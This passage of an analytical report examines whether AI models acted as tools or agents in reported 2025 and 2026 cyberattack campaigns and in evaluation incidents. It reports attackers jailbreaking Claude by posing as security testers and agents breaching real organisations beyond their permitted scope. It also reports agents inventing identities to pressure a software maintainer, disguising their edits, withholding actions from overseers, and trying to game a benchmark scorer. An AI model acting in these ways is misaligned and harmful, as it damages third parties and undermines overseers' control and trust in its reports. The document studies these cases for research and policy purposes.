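The AI's autonomy grew mainly in carrying out steps and choosing methods. The extortionist behind GTG-2002 had apparently switched off Claude's requests for confirmation already in 2025, but in 2026 more attackers let AI work without approvals, for longer and against more victims at once. In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters". That description fits the operator of GTG-20006, who corrected workflows when needed, but the Cairn hacker seems to have left the agents alone for hours.

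AI's role in choosing target organisations grew less than one might infer from the number of victims. Operators increasingly described a category and let software fill in the names, but GTG-2002's victims had already come partly from scans. The increase would be clearer if an AI had compared several organisations and decided which was worth attacking. GTG-10007's expanding set of targets and the PaperCut list come closest, but neither disclosure shows that a model made that judgement.

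Even the growth in steps and methods is hard to measure from these disclosures. Fagerland could watch only criminals who had carelessly left Cairn exposed, and they may also be careless about supervising their agents. More careful attackers may still approve every break-in, and would be less likely to appear in reports.

There is no sign that AI's role in setting aims has grown. The operators wanted money, intelligence or the exposure of political opponents before the agents started work, and none of the disclosures describes an agent that replaced those aims with its own. Google hasn't identified the person behind exploit_agent, so that person's aim is an inference from the stolen data and the choice of victims.

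## Deciding whose goals the AI pursued

As far as anyone knows, people started all of these campaigns for their own ends. This largely settles goal origin, meaning who or what supplied the aim that the AI's actions served, but only for the overall aim. A spy who wants a company's secrets also needs a way into its network, a password for the right database and a means of telling valuable files from worthless ones. In GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025, Claude worked out many of these smaller aims itself. One can conclude that Claude was a tool that other people used, or that the difference between using a tool and delegating to an agent has started to break down.

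### The case for plain misuse

Both 2025 campaigns easily fit the definition of misuse. The spies picked the organisations and approved the break-ins. The extortionist ranked the kinds of target and wanted the money. Nothing in Anthropic's disclosures suggests that Claude would have attacked anyone without their direction. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy writes that robots were no different from screwdrivers, cars or telephones as long as people used them as mere tools. He thinks this comparison no longer holds for more sophisticated robots, but someone who regards the campaigns as plain misuse can argue that it still holds for Claude.

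The attackers could also have replaced Claude, which supports this argument. Anthropic's estimate compared Claude's work to that of a ten-person team, and a well-funded agency could have hired ten people. Better scripts might have handled the scanning and password testing. The spies would still have stolen the same data from the same victims.

However, the two substitutes support different conclusions. A script is a tool, but a hired hacker is an agent, since he chooses his methods, understands the job and can go to prison for it. The argument from replacement is a good argument for misuse, because it shows that someone deliberately planned the harm. It is a rather poor argument for the strict tool view, because it doesn't show that Claude was a tool if only a hired hacker could have done some of Claude's work, such as writing an exploit for a flaw discovered an hour earlier.

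Hired hackers also have aims of their own. They want to be paid, and they may keep a copy of the data, betray their employer or refuse to attack a hospital. Anthropic reports no comparable behavior by Claude in either campaign, except that the spies had to lie to it to get its help.

Malfunction is a simpler explanation for Claude's invented findings than a purpose different from the operator's, even though no operator wants a password that doesn't work. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude to run a small office vending machine at a profit. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them and proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When the Wall Street Journal tried an improved version in its own offices, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.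 These losses are not a good reason to infer that Claude wanted to lose money.

A defender of the agent view can answer that "malfunction" is only a label. If training rewards apparent success, as the scenario AI 2027 supposes, a model may learn to claim success whether or not it has achieved any. That tendency would be neither random nor requested by the operator. This is a fair point about where the errors come from, but if Claude had been sabotaging the spies, one would expect a pattern, such as false reports about the most sensitive victims or real discoveries it withheld. Anthropic mentions neither. The exaggerations wasted the operators' time and, so far as anyone can tell, served no purpose of Claude's.

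### Where the line blurs

Claude used methods that its operators could not have specified beforehand, because they didn't know which flaws it would find. Those methods could still serve an aim that somebody else chose, just as a chess program pursues the goal its programmers gave it when it finds moves they never thought of. The comparison is weaker as an argument that nothing has changed, because a chess program can only move pieces on a board, while Claude's choices determined which employees' passwords the attackers stole and which systems they reached.

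There is little evidence for the argument that GTG-1002's operators did not always understand what the AI was doing. They questioned results that looked wrong, which takes some understanding. The argument fits the criminals of GTG-50014 in 2026 much better, because Anthropic reports that they often didn't understand the systems they had broken into. Even so, not understanding how the AI pursued their goal doesn't change what that goal was.

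The spies' deception of Claude is an argument against treating it as an ordinary tool. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping to test defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part, since it trains the model extensively to avoid harmful behaviour. If the spies had to hide the purpose of the work, then Claude's cooperation depended on what that purpose appeared to be, whereas an ordinary tool works the same way whatever it is used for.

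But people can trick a safeguard that has no aims. Some cars have a lock that tests the driver's breath for alcohol, and a drunk driver can defeat it by having a sober friend blow into the tube. The driver has deceived the device in a sense, but the aim he frustrated belonged to whoever required the lock. On this reading, Claude was like the lock, and the spies deceived Anthropic by getting past it.

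The breath test takes one measurement and is separate from the engine, whereas Claude both carries out the hacking and responds to the operators' explanation for it, including who they say they are and whom they claim to be helping. That makes Claude more like a deceived employee than a deceived lock. The resemblance shows that the safeguard was sophisticated, but not that Claude wanted anything from the victims.

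The operators' deception counts slightly against the idea that Claude had harmful goals, because an AI that wanted to break into companies would not have needed a harmless reason to do so. The operators had to get around a reluctance that Anthropic had trained into the model. This reluctance was arguably Claude's own, just as a person's conscience is their own even though they got it from their parents. If so, Claude had a goal of avoiding harm, and the operators defeated it. This would make Claude more of an agent, but it would not support the agent view's predictions of harm.

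It is also unclear how necessary the deception was. Anthropic has not published a test of what Claude would have done if the spies had told the truth. The company has some interest in saying the spies "manipulated" its model, because the word makes Claude sound like another victim. In the extortion campaign, Claude wrote ransom notes, so either it believed a very weak cover story or its safeguards failed with little deception. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of the spies' attack eventually triggered detection, even though Claude had accepted their explanation.

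### The four marks of agency

Part of this dispute is about what counts as an agent. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal from its operators or designers without concrete instructions on how to do it.
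- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a human stepping in.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

In their example, a person doing a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, open the papers and write the notes, while a more agentic system needs only the topic. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agentic AI systems, uses the same four characteristics and also does not choose among the competing definitions of an agent.

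The ratings below apply the four marks to the 2025 campaigns. They are judgements based on Anthropic's accounts.

| Mark of agency | GTG-1002, espionage | GTG-2002, extortion |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High within each task, though the scaffold had already narrowed the tasks | High, because the instruction file left many tactical decisions open |
| Directness of impact | High between approval points | High, if the criminal really had switched off the confirmation requests |
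| Goal-directedness | High, towards access and data | High, towards data and payment |
| Long-term planning | Moderate, with hours of linked decisions but a scaffold that kept the records and managed the phases | Unclear, because the criminal also kept directing the work |

Claude therefore had a good deal of agency in both campaigns, more than a vulnerability scanner has. Chan and colleagues make a similar contrast with factory robots. They call many of these robots autonomous because they run for long periods without an operator, but don't call them agents because they affect only the product they are making.

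The four marks of agency don't show whose goals a system pursues. The definition of underspecification assumes that an operator or designer provides the goal. Goal-directedness requires only that the system act "as if" it had an objective, wherever the objective came from. A system could score as high as possible on all four while doing exactly what a criminal asked. Anyone who concludes from Claude's agency that it has goals of its own is making an inference that Chan and colleagues do not make.

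Chan and colleagues also argue that people who rule out AI agency from the start will not notice when they are giving up decisions to a machine. They share the worry of critics who call AI agency a myth that hides the people responsible, but they insist that calling a system an agent doesn't move any moral responsibility onto it. They point out that courts can hold employers liable for negligent hiring when their employees cause harm. By the same reasoning, an attacker can't escape blame by saying that Claude chose the exploit.

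Chan and colleagues draw on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal gives an agent a task without saying how to do it, and the two have different information and incentives. Usually the principal worries about what the agent is hiding. GTG-1002 was unusual because the spies were also hiding the purpose of the job from Claude. They needed to check Claude's results because it overstated them, and the approval points helped them do this. They split the work into innocent-looking tasks so that Claude would know less about its purpose.

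### Action without moral responsibility

Some philosophers consider it unnecessary to ask what Claude wanted. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that something can be a moral agent, meaning a source of good or evil actions, without free will, mental states or responsibility. They propose that an agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes).

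Whether something meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. A language model by itself fails the test of autonomy because it does nothing until somebody sends it text. Claude inside a scaffold that keeps sending it new tasks passes, at least for an observer who looks at the whole system from outside. Adaptability also depends on the observer. An operator would have seen Claude change its approach after reading an error message, while an engineer at Anthropic would have seen a trained model, whose internal settings don't normally change while it works, respond to a growing text.

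*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* presses this objection. It separates the user's view of an agent from the designer's, and argues that if an agent runs on a table of rules it can't modify, then it is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Applied strictly to GTG-1002, this would make Anthropic fully responsible, which seems wrong. Anthropic didn't write Claude's behaviour line by line like a table of rules, and the spies deliberately got around the restrictions Anthropic had tried to build in. The rule would also leave no blame for the people who ordered the break-ins, so it can't be the right one for a case of misuse.

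Floridi and Sanders would judge Claude's conduct by a threshold. An observer defines acceptable conduct in observable terms, and the agent is morally evil if any of its actions crosses the threshold. If entering other people's computers without permission counts as crossing it, Claude did so many times. Floridi and Sanders use "evil" in a sense that carries no blame.

Véliz rejects the whole approach in *Moral zombies*. She compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically identical to people but have no experiences. She argues that algorithms can't be autonomous or accountable, mainly because they aren't sentient and so lack the moral understanding that an agent needs. If she is right, holding Claude accountable for anything is a mistake.

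Neither side of this disagreement blames Claude, and both leave room to blame the spies. They disagree about whether "accountability" is a sensible word for what happens to the model afterwards, when its developer examines, retrains or restricts it. Lemieux and Abouzeid side with Floridi and Sanders and treat AI systems as sources of action to which accountability applies. They also draw on work that separates culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility (the duty to prevent harm). In GTG-1002, the operators were culpable. Anthropic owed the public an explanation of how its safeguards had failed, and it has an active responsibility to stop the next group. Claude can be the source of the actions without reducing the operators' culpability or Anthropic's responsibilities.

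### An agent used as an instrument

These distinctions suggest a middle position, in which Claude was an agent that people used as an instrument. People often use one another this way. For example, a smuggler can use a courier to carry drugs in a sealed package. The courier acts as an agent when he chooses the route and deals with delays, even though he may not know what is inside.

The position that Claude made real choices in service of the operators' aims could be wrong in two ways. Claude may have made no real choices, in which case it was an ordinary tool. This is unlikely, given that Claude wrote exploits for flaws that nobody had told it about. Or its choices may have served something other than the operators' aims, which is harder to check because nobody can observe a goal directly.

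Bollinger and colleagues take a formula from the work of Voudouris and co-authors, p(v | π, θ), which gives the probability of a behaviour v given a context π and the system's hidden properties θ. An AI system shows its dispositions only in particular circumstances, just as a glass shows that it is fragile only when something hits it. So the investigator holds θ fixed, changes π and sees whether v changes. To find out where a goal came from, the investigator treats the operator's instructions as part of the context and whatever training left in the model as part of the hidden properties. The aim probably came from the operator if the AI's behaviour changes whenever the instructions do, and from the model if the AI keeps pursuing the same thing whatever anyone tells it.

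The two 2025 campaigns provide a crude version of this comparison. Claude sorted stolen data by how much money it could bring in when working for a criminal, and by intelligence value when working for spies. Its criteria matched its users' goals, as the instrument position predicts. The comparison is far from an experiment, because the victims, the scaffolds and possibly the versions of Claude also differed. It also can't rule out that Claude was obeying only for the time being, like Agent-4 in AI 2027.

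Anthropic could run a better test with its own model on a network built for the purpose. It could vary only the stated aim between runs, then cancel each job halfway through. If Claude is only an instrument, it should stop when the job is cancelled. If it kept collecting passwords after the cancellation, or hid some of them, that would be strong evidence against the instrument position.

Treating Claude as an agent that the attackers used leads to nearly the same predictions about its behaviour as the loose tool view. On either view, the AI would be expected to keep working towards the person's aim without supervision. The views differ mainly in what investigators should study. Both give reason to study the attackers, but if Claude was an agent, investigators should also study why it accepted the attackers' story, because the next group may tell a similar one.

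### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long dealt with this arrangement when the intermediary is human. Most serious crimes require both forbidden conduct (actus reus) and a guilty mind (mens rea). Suppose a poisoner fills a syringe and tells a nurse that it contains medicine, and the injection kills the patient. Because the nurse has no guilty mind, the law treats the nurse as an innocent agent and the poisoner as the murderer, as if he had given the injection himself. The same applies to someone who sends a young child to steal. *Modes of Liability for AI Enabled Crimes* lists perpetration through another person, or indirect perpetration, as a mode of liability in international criminal law, alongside instigation and aiding and abetting.

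Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) extended this idea to machines in the first of three models. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a Bar News article for barristers in New South Wales, calls his work one of the more influential in the area and explains that all three models are meant to identify when an AI's conduct can satisfy both requirements of a crime.

In Hallevy's perpetration-via-another model, the AI is an innocent agent, and the guilty person is whoever programmed it or used it to commit the offence. The natural-probable-consequence model covers offences that the people involved did not plan but should have foreseen. It can apply to someone who was careless, or to someone who set out to commit one crime with an AI that went on to commit another. In the direct liability model, the AI itself is the offender if it performed the conduct and had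 what the law accepts as the necessary mental state. The models can apply together, so prosecuting the AI would not excuse the people.

| Hallevy's model | Who is liable | Fit with GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetration via another | The operators | Good, since they intended the intrusions, deceived Claude and approved the main steps |
| Natural probable consequence | Whoever should have foreseen an unplanned offence | Poor, because Anthropic reports no offence outside the operators' plan |
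| Direct liability | Claude | Poor, because it is not a legal person and had apparently accepted that the work was legitimate |

The first model fits GTG-1002 well. Deception is a classic way to make someone an innocent agent, and the spies deceived Claude about whether the systems' owners had agreed, which is what separates a security test from a crime. It doesn't matter much that they couldn't name every machine in advance. Someone who sends another person into a house to steal valuables is responsible for the stolen silver even without knowing where it was kept.

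The extortion campaign, GTG-2002, fits less well. A human assistant who wrote those ransom notes could hardly claim to be innocent. Claude could count as innocent only if, like the child in the example, it is incapable of the guilty mind the law requires. Anyone who thinks Claude is capable of one will find Hallevy's direct liability model more attractive for this campaign than for GTG-1002.

The natural-probable-consequence model would matter if an AI went beyond its operators' plan. If Claude had broken into a supplier that no operator had mentioned, or crashed a hospital's systems while looking for passwords, a prosecutor could argue that the operators should have foreseen it. The model would be much harder to use against Anthropic. The company knew that criminals might misuse Claude, but hacking offences usually require knowledge or intent, and carelessness about somebody else's crime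 is rarely enough.

Direct liability is the most speculative of the three models. Bar News compares it with the criminal liability of companies, which courts can convict although a company has no mind of its own. But legislatures made companies legal persons with money that a court can take, and nobody has done that for Claude. Even if a court treated stored information as knowledge, it would have to accept that the spies had given Claude false information. Hallevy's *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* argues that all three models work within the current definitions of criminal law. For GTG-1002, at least, the existing rules apply to the operators whether or not the AI is guilty of anything.

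The legal answer is less useful for deciding between the tool view and the agent view, because the operators are equally guilty whether they committed the crime with Claude as a tool or through Claude as an innocent agent. A conviction would establish whose plan it was but would leave open how much of an agent Claude was.

### When the operator acts for a state

A similar rule applies between countries. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body, adopted articles on state responsibility. Under Article 8, the conduct of a person or group counts as the act of a state if they are acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. Support alone is not enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for everything they did.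 The court required effective control of the particular operations.

For GTG-1002, the relevant relationship is between China and the operators. Anthropic's phrase "state-sponsored" could mean that the operators were government employees, contractors under orders, or independent hackers with official encouragement. If they were employees of the Ministry of State Security, China would be responsible for them as part of the state, and Article 8 would not be needed. If they were contractors, somebody would have to show that China had directed or controlled the intrusions. China denies involvement, and Anthropic has not published evidence on this point.

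Article 8 covers persons and groups, so a state that orders them to break into a foreign ministry is responsible whether they type the commands themselves or have an AI such as Claude do it. Responsibility would be harder to establish if an AI went well beyond its orders and attacked, say, a hospital in a third country. The government might then claim that it never directed that attack. This claim would be weak if its own employees had started the system and left it running, but stronger if the operators were only loosely connected to the state.

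### Between accident and attack

Legal categories start from a known offender, but people trying to detect harmful AI activity often have to start without one. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how to detect a loss of control over AI. They exclude deliberate misuse because, they write, in such cases "the AI is a tool, and the threat actor is human". That rule excludes both 2025 campaigns from their study.

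Yet the three experts interviewed about behavioural signs of AI activity repeatedly questioned whether the categories are so distinct. One, an AI safety researcher, distinguished accident risks, in which a system causes harm unintentionally, from offence risks, in which someone deliberately uses it as a weapon. He expected many real incidents to fall between the two, with a person giving an autonomous agent a broad task and the agent carrying it out by methods that nobody prompted or authorised. A cybersecurity practitioner said that he had carried out every one of his attacks through a machine, even before language models were common. He thought that combining human and AI work might become the normal way to conduct cyber operations.

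These are three people's opinions, and all three acknowledged that there was no well-documented case of a fully autonomous rogue attack to test them against. The researcher's description also fits the 2025 campaigns only in part. Claude certainly used methods that nobody had prompted. Whether those methods were unauthorised depends on whose rules one applies, and the spies would presumably have accepted any method that worked. A clearer in-between case would be an agent breaking into a system to complete a harmless task, since the person who set the task would probably have objected.

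Bollinger and colleagues keep their separate category despite the interviews, which is defensible for a study of this kind. Investigators who find a human attacker can arrest him, ban his accounts or confront his government, but none of these would help against an AI that nobody is directing. The category is easier to apply after an investigation than before one, however. One expert pointed out that defenders can observe only behaviour, not goals. Another said that staff who monitor networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because their job is to stop it. The paper therefore concludes that a detection system should flag abnormal behaviour whether it comes from human malice or a misaligned machine.

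The signs that the experts considered most reliable could easily mislead an investigator about whose goals an AI pursued. All three experts favoured looking at what a system produces, and two signs came up consistently. One was excessive thoroughness, since human attackers usually do the minimum and an AI need not. The other was a mismatch between great ability and a trivial objective. In GTG-1002, Claude catalogued hundreds of services and documented every phase of the attack, which a tired human hacker might well have skipped. A defender who saw only that activity might reasonably conclude that an AI was acting alone, even though an operator had chosen the target and was waiting for the report.

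## Comparing the campaigns with intrusions that no attacker ordered

Every campaign described so far had an attacker behind it, so none of them shows what similar AI systems do when nobody wants to harm the victim. Several intrusions in 2026 come closer. AI agents broke into real organisations, or tried to, while developers and government testers were measuring the agents' hacking ability. The testers wanted nothing from the victims and mostly didn't know there were any. But they had told the agents to attack something, so the comparison removes only the malicious operator.

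### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI told each agent that it could use only one specified flaw and that any other method would fail. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face.

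The agents chose to target Hugging Face themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the choice to an agent with an impossible task. That agent noticed that Hugging Face stored a restricted dataset from a similar benchmark and suggested asking the other agents for login details. A day later, another agent found some that worked. When an agent demonstrated a way in on 11 July, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined. They reached private database records and code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

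The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But their written reasoning suggests they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify them if they hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

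Anthropic reported nothing like this attack in the 2025 campaigns. The agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, but most joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90 percent of them quickly took part. A few refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical", in a passage that Lemieux and Abouzeid quote from OpenAI's report. The loose agent view predicts roughly this outcome, in which a person sets a task and the AI attacks a third party because doing so might help finish it.

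Some evidence also supports the strict agent view. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. One described its contribution as "altruistic". Such an experiment served neither OpenAI nor the task OpenAI had given that agent. However, many volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own chances, and other agents were pressing them to go ahead. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The information was also meant to help the others pass OpenAI's tests. If training had made the agents too cooperative, that would explain their behavior at least as well as a goal of their own would.

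The evidence is much better than for GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025, because outsiders could examine it. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation research organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report, and the investigators couldn't question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents. They also had too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the attackers' perspective uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied.

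### Real companies in place of practice targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in these incidents, four of them against the same organisation. That rate, about one run in 23,500, is a poor measure of how willing Claude is to attack a real company, because most of the other runs presumably gave it no opportunity. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a later review found a fourth incident, which the first search had missed.

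In all four incidents, an outside partner had built the exercise, and Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because the environment was misconfigured. The instructions also did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Nobody had forbidden it to break into real companies, apparently because nobody thought it could reach one.

*Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the three Claude models involved in the first three incidents behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised one but took its ability to reach the company as permission to attack. Claude Mythos 5 did the most damage. It published a malicious package in a public software registry,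 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

The spies behind GTG-1002 had put Claude in a similar position by telling it that it was testing defences for legitimate security firms. In both cases Claude had false information about whether the target's owner had agreed, although the spies had lied to it deliberately and the other case resulted from a tester's mistake. In Anthropic's follow-up experiments, Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, which suggests that the spies had good reason to lie. This evidence is indirect, because the spies used earlier models and told a different story.

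OpenAI (2026) reports a simpler incident of the same kind. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for OpenAI, had invented a target whose name happened to match a real website. Irregular incorrectly told the model that it had no internet access, and the model broke into the real site. The AI attacked what its instructions appeared to describe, so it is hard to call this a departure from them. According to OpenAI, Irregular had also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment.

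### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The instructions did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet.

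AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and posed as them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

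Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. It reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and it put attack code on a server that was reachable from the internet. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 percent). The other five models had none in 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look, because most of the actions came from one long line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

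AISI had already seen milder behaviour of this kind. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in an earlier set of AISI's security tests sometimes took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. The models often did not disclose these actions afterwards.

GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, behaved similarly in simulations. The security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, citing OpenAI's own documentation, reports that Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks in independent evaluations. Supply-chain attacks reach victims through the software they rely on. Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it.

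OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face attack, to see what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. Astra may have learned to stay within the authorised target in that situation but not in others. Differences in ability also make models hard to compare. A more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts, so its count of completed attacks would be higher even if it was no more inclined to start them.

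Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, expresses this difficulty as e = a × b, where e is the probability that an agent causes an effect outside its permitted scope on a given occasion, a is the probability that it tries to, and b is the probability that it succeeds if it tries. You can't tell from a high e alone whether the agent is more disobedient or the target is easier.

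### Who acted, and why

Lemieux and Abouzeid make a related distinction in their analysis of 18 incidents from 2026, including those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. They separately rate the evidence that an autonomous agent acted and the evidence of why it did. The incidents at all three organisations get a high rating for the first but only a medium rating for the second. For example, OpenAI's logs leave little doubt that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the benchmark's solutions.

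An agent's written reasoning doesn't settle such disagreements. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat it like a person's account of their own conduct, which may be incomplete or self-serving. Anthropic's experience supports this caution. In July, the company blamed its incidents more on the test setup and how people had run it than on misaligned models, partly because its models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. In one experiment, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Nobody doubted that Claude had carried out the break-ins, even as Anthropic's explanation changed.

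Lemieux and Abouzeid prefer an explanation from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal they cannot reach by approved means often substitute their own. ExploitGym fits this pattern well. No model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the agents' discussion concerned those 198. That is about 47 times as much discussion per unsolved task as per solved one, a ratio Bouke also reports. The AISI runs fit less well, because some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions and a permitted way to finish.

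Lemieux and Abouzeid call any rule-breaking system deviant, so the term would cover both a system that misread its instructions and one that ignored them. That makes it safer than "malicious" or "disobedient", but it can contribute little to the dispute between the tool view and the agent view.

In the campaigns that attackers directed, the uncertainty is mostly about how much of the work and planning Claude did. Its reason for acting is less uncertain. For example, it is fairly clear that Claude stole data for an extortionist because the extortionist told it to.

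### The case for badly configured tests

A sceptic can accept all these facts and blame the testers. An entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the Anthropic cases to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry is AI-generated and carries little authority, but the argument is reasonable. The testers asked for hacking, removed the usual filters, and in several cases unintentionally gave the agents a connection or a task. AISI accepts that its own design choices partly enabled what happened. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI saw a hundredfold reduction in such behaviour when it used the safeguards of its commercial products.

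Bouke's audit of 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this argument. In 20 of them, the environment allowed the out-of-scope action to have an effect. Six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within the rules. Bouke models the risk of such tasks by assuming that, on each attempt, an unmonitored agent has a constant probability e of going out of bounds and a constant probability g of stopping safely. If the agent can't complete the task and has unlimited attempts, the probability that it eventually goes out of bounds is e/(e + g). This is one half when e and g are both 1 percent, and one in ten when g rises to 9 percent. Bouke also cites a coding benchmark in which cheating fell from 54 to 9 percent once the AI could abandon an impossible task.

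But a bad test can't be the whole explanation. When Anthropic repeated its incidents under controlled conditions, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80 percent of runs and newer models in about 30 percent. The environment was equally permissive for all of them, so the difference must come from the models. Thirteen of Bouke's 22 incidents also involved agents that continued when they could have stopped. A bad test explains the Hugging Face intrusion least well, because agents there recognised that they were exceeding their scope.

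Not every case began with a hacking task, either. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an analysis by Transluce, an independent research laboratory, of agents that were only trying to collect public data. Three times in May and June 2026, when ordinary retrieval failed, agents probed the data providers' websites for security flaws. The providers were a university library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health agency. None of the attacks succeeded, and Transluce could link only two of them to OpenAI's agents. Still, the experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues lacked a clear in-between case, in which an AI attacks a system to finish a harmless job. These agents come closest to providing one.

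In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way that the person never wanted. The name fits most of the evidence, because the agents pursued goals that people had given them and the trouble came from how they did it. Someone who holds the loose tool view can still call this a malfunction, but it included choosing a victim and inventing people to deceive a stranger.

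### Attackers whose agents exceed their orders

The published accounts of the 2025 and 2026 campaigns contain no documented case of a malicious operator's agent going beyond or against the operator's orders. Lemieux and Abouzeid can't supply one, because they left out incidents in which a person directed the misuse.

A few episodes in the campaigns come close to intrusions that no attacker ordered. In Anthropic's worked example from GTG-1002, Claude created an extra account in the victim's database without asking, but the spies would almost certainly have approved. Storm-0940's 151,000 failed password guesses may have annoyed its operators, though they look more like clumsy automation than disobedience. Claude's invented findings were unwelcome, but they were errors in the assigned work and did not extend it to new targets.

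There are good reasons to expect such cases. Attackers have used Anthropic's Opus models, and in testing Opus 4.7 treated a company it could reach as one it was allowed to attack. But Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Mythos models, although Mythos 5 exceeded its scope more often than any other model in AISI's tests. If criminals gain access to similar models, their agents may well attack organisations that the criminals would rather have left alone, such as a hospital or a company in their own country.

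If an attacker's AI agent disobeyed the attacker, it would be easy to miss. Attackers seldom tell an AI what not to do, so there may be no order for it to break, and the victim sees an attack either way. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that security reporting assumes a malicious actor who exploits a system and an operator who suffers the harm. A report built on that assumption has no obvious place to record that an attacker's own agent disobeyed. AI companies also tend to treat malicious use of a model and unauthorised action by the model as separate dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, lists them as separate pathways to severe harm.

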